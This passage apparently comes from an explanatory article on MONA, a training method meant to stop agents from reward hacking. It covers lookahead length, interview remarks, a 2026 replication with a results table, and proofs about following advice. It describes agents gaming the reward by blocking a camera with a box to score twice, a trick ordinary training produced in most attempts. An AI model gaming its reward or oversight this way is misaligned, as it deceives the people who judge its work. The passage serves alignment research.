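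A designer can also let the agent add up rewards over a few steps and rely on approval for what comes after. On the grid with the camera, agents that looked further ahead hacked more often. However, when the approval was inaccurate, the agent had to look a few steps ahead to do the task reliably. Even with quite inaccurate approval, it performed well without hacking over a range of lookahead lengths.

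Longer steps have a similar effect. Lindner told Filan that one might let a research agent work for an hour before judging its approach, instead of judging only the result after a day. He thinks the ideal step is the longest one in which the agent can't do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't undo. He also said that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them, so it was still unclear in June 2025 how much performance the method loses.

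Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when the approval is learned. In the grid with the camera, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block its view with a box and then push in two boxes for twice the reward. Heath first confirmed the original results from the published data, then trained a model to predict which actions lead to the intended behaviour and which to hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

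| Training | Attempts with hacking | Attempts done as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath attributes the low success in the last row to too little training. This is plausible, because that agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. The lack of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely do the task may be unable to cheat at it.

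### Following advice

An agent that maximises approval one step at a time does what the person would advise, which may be better than what the person would do. Suppose someone in the corridor steps right half the time and otherwise stands still. If they correctly predict their own results, they value D at about 0.91 and C at about 0.74. From C, stepping right therefore scores 0.82 and standing still 0.67. An agent that picks the higher-scoring action will step right every time and reach the goal sooner than the person would.

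Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the MONA agent gets at least as much reward as the expert from every state. If it equals the value under an optimal policy, the agent's policy is also optimal. Both proofs assume accurate forecasts. In the MONA experiments, the approval came from language models or calculations rather than people. Evidence that human feedback can work this way comes mainly from TAMER and similar systems, on much simpler tasks.

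This method comes closest, of the uses of human forecasts discussed so far, to making an agent complete tasks as a human would. The agent has no reason to linger in a good position, because it doesn't add up its scores. It also follows the person's preferences about how to do a task. If someone scores each of the office robot's moves and gives the higher score to going around the meeting room, the robot goes around. Potential-based shaping could not achieve this.

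The robot also follows the person's mistakes. If the person wrongly believes something is blocking the way around, they will send the robot through the meeting. It will keep going through the meeting until the person changes their advice, even if its sensors show the way around is clear.
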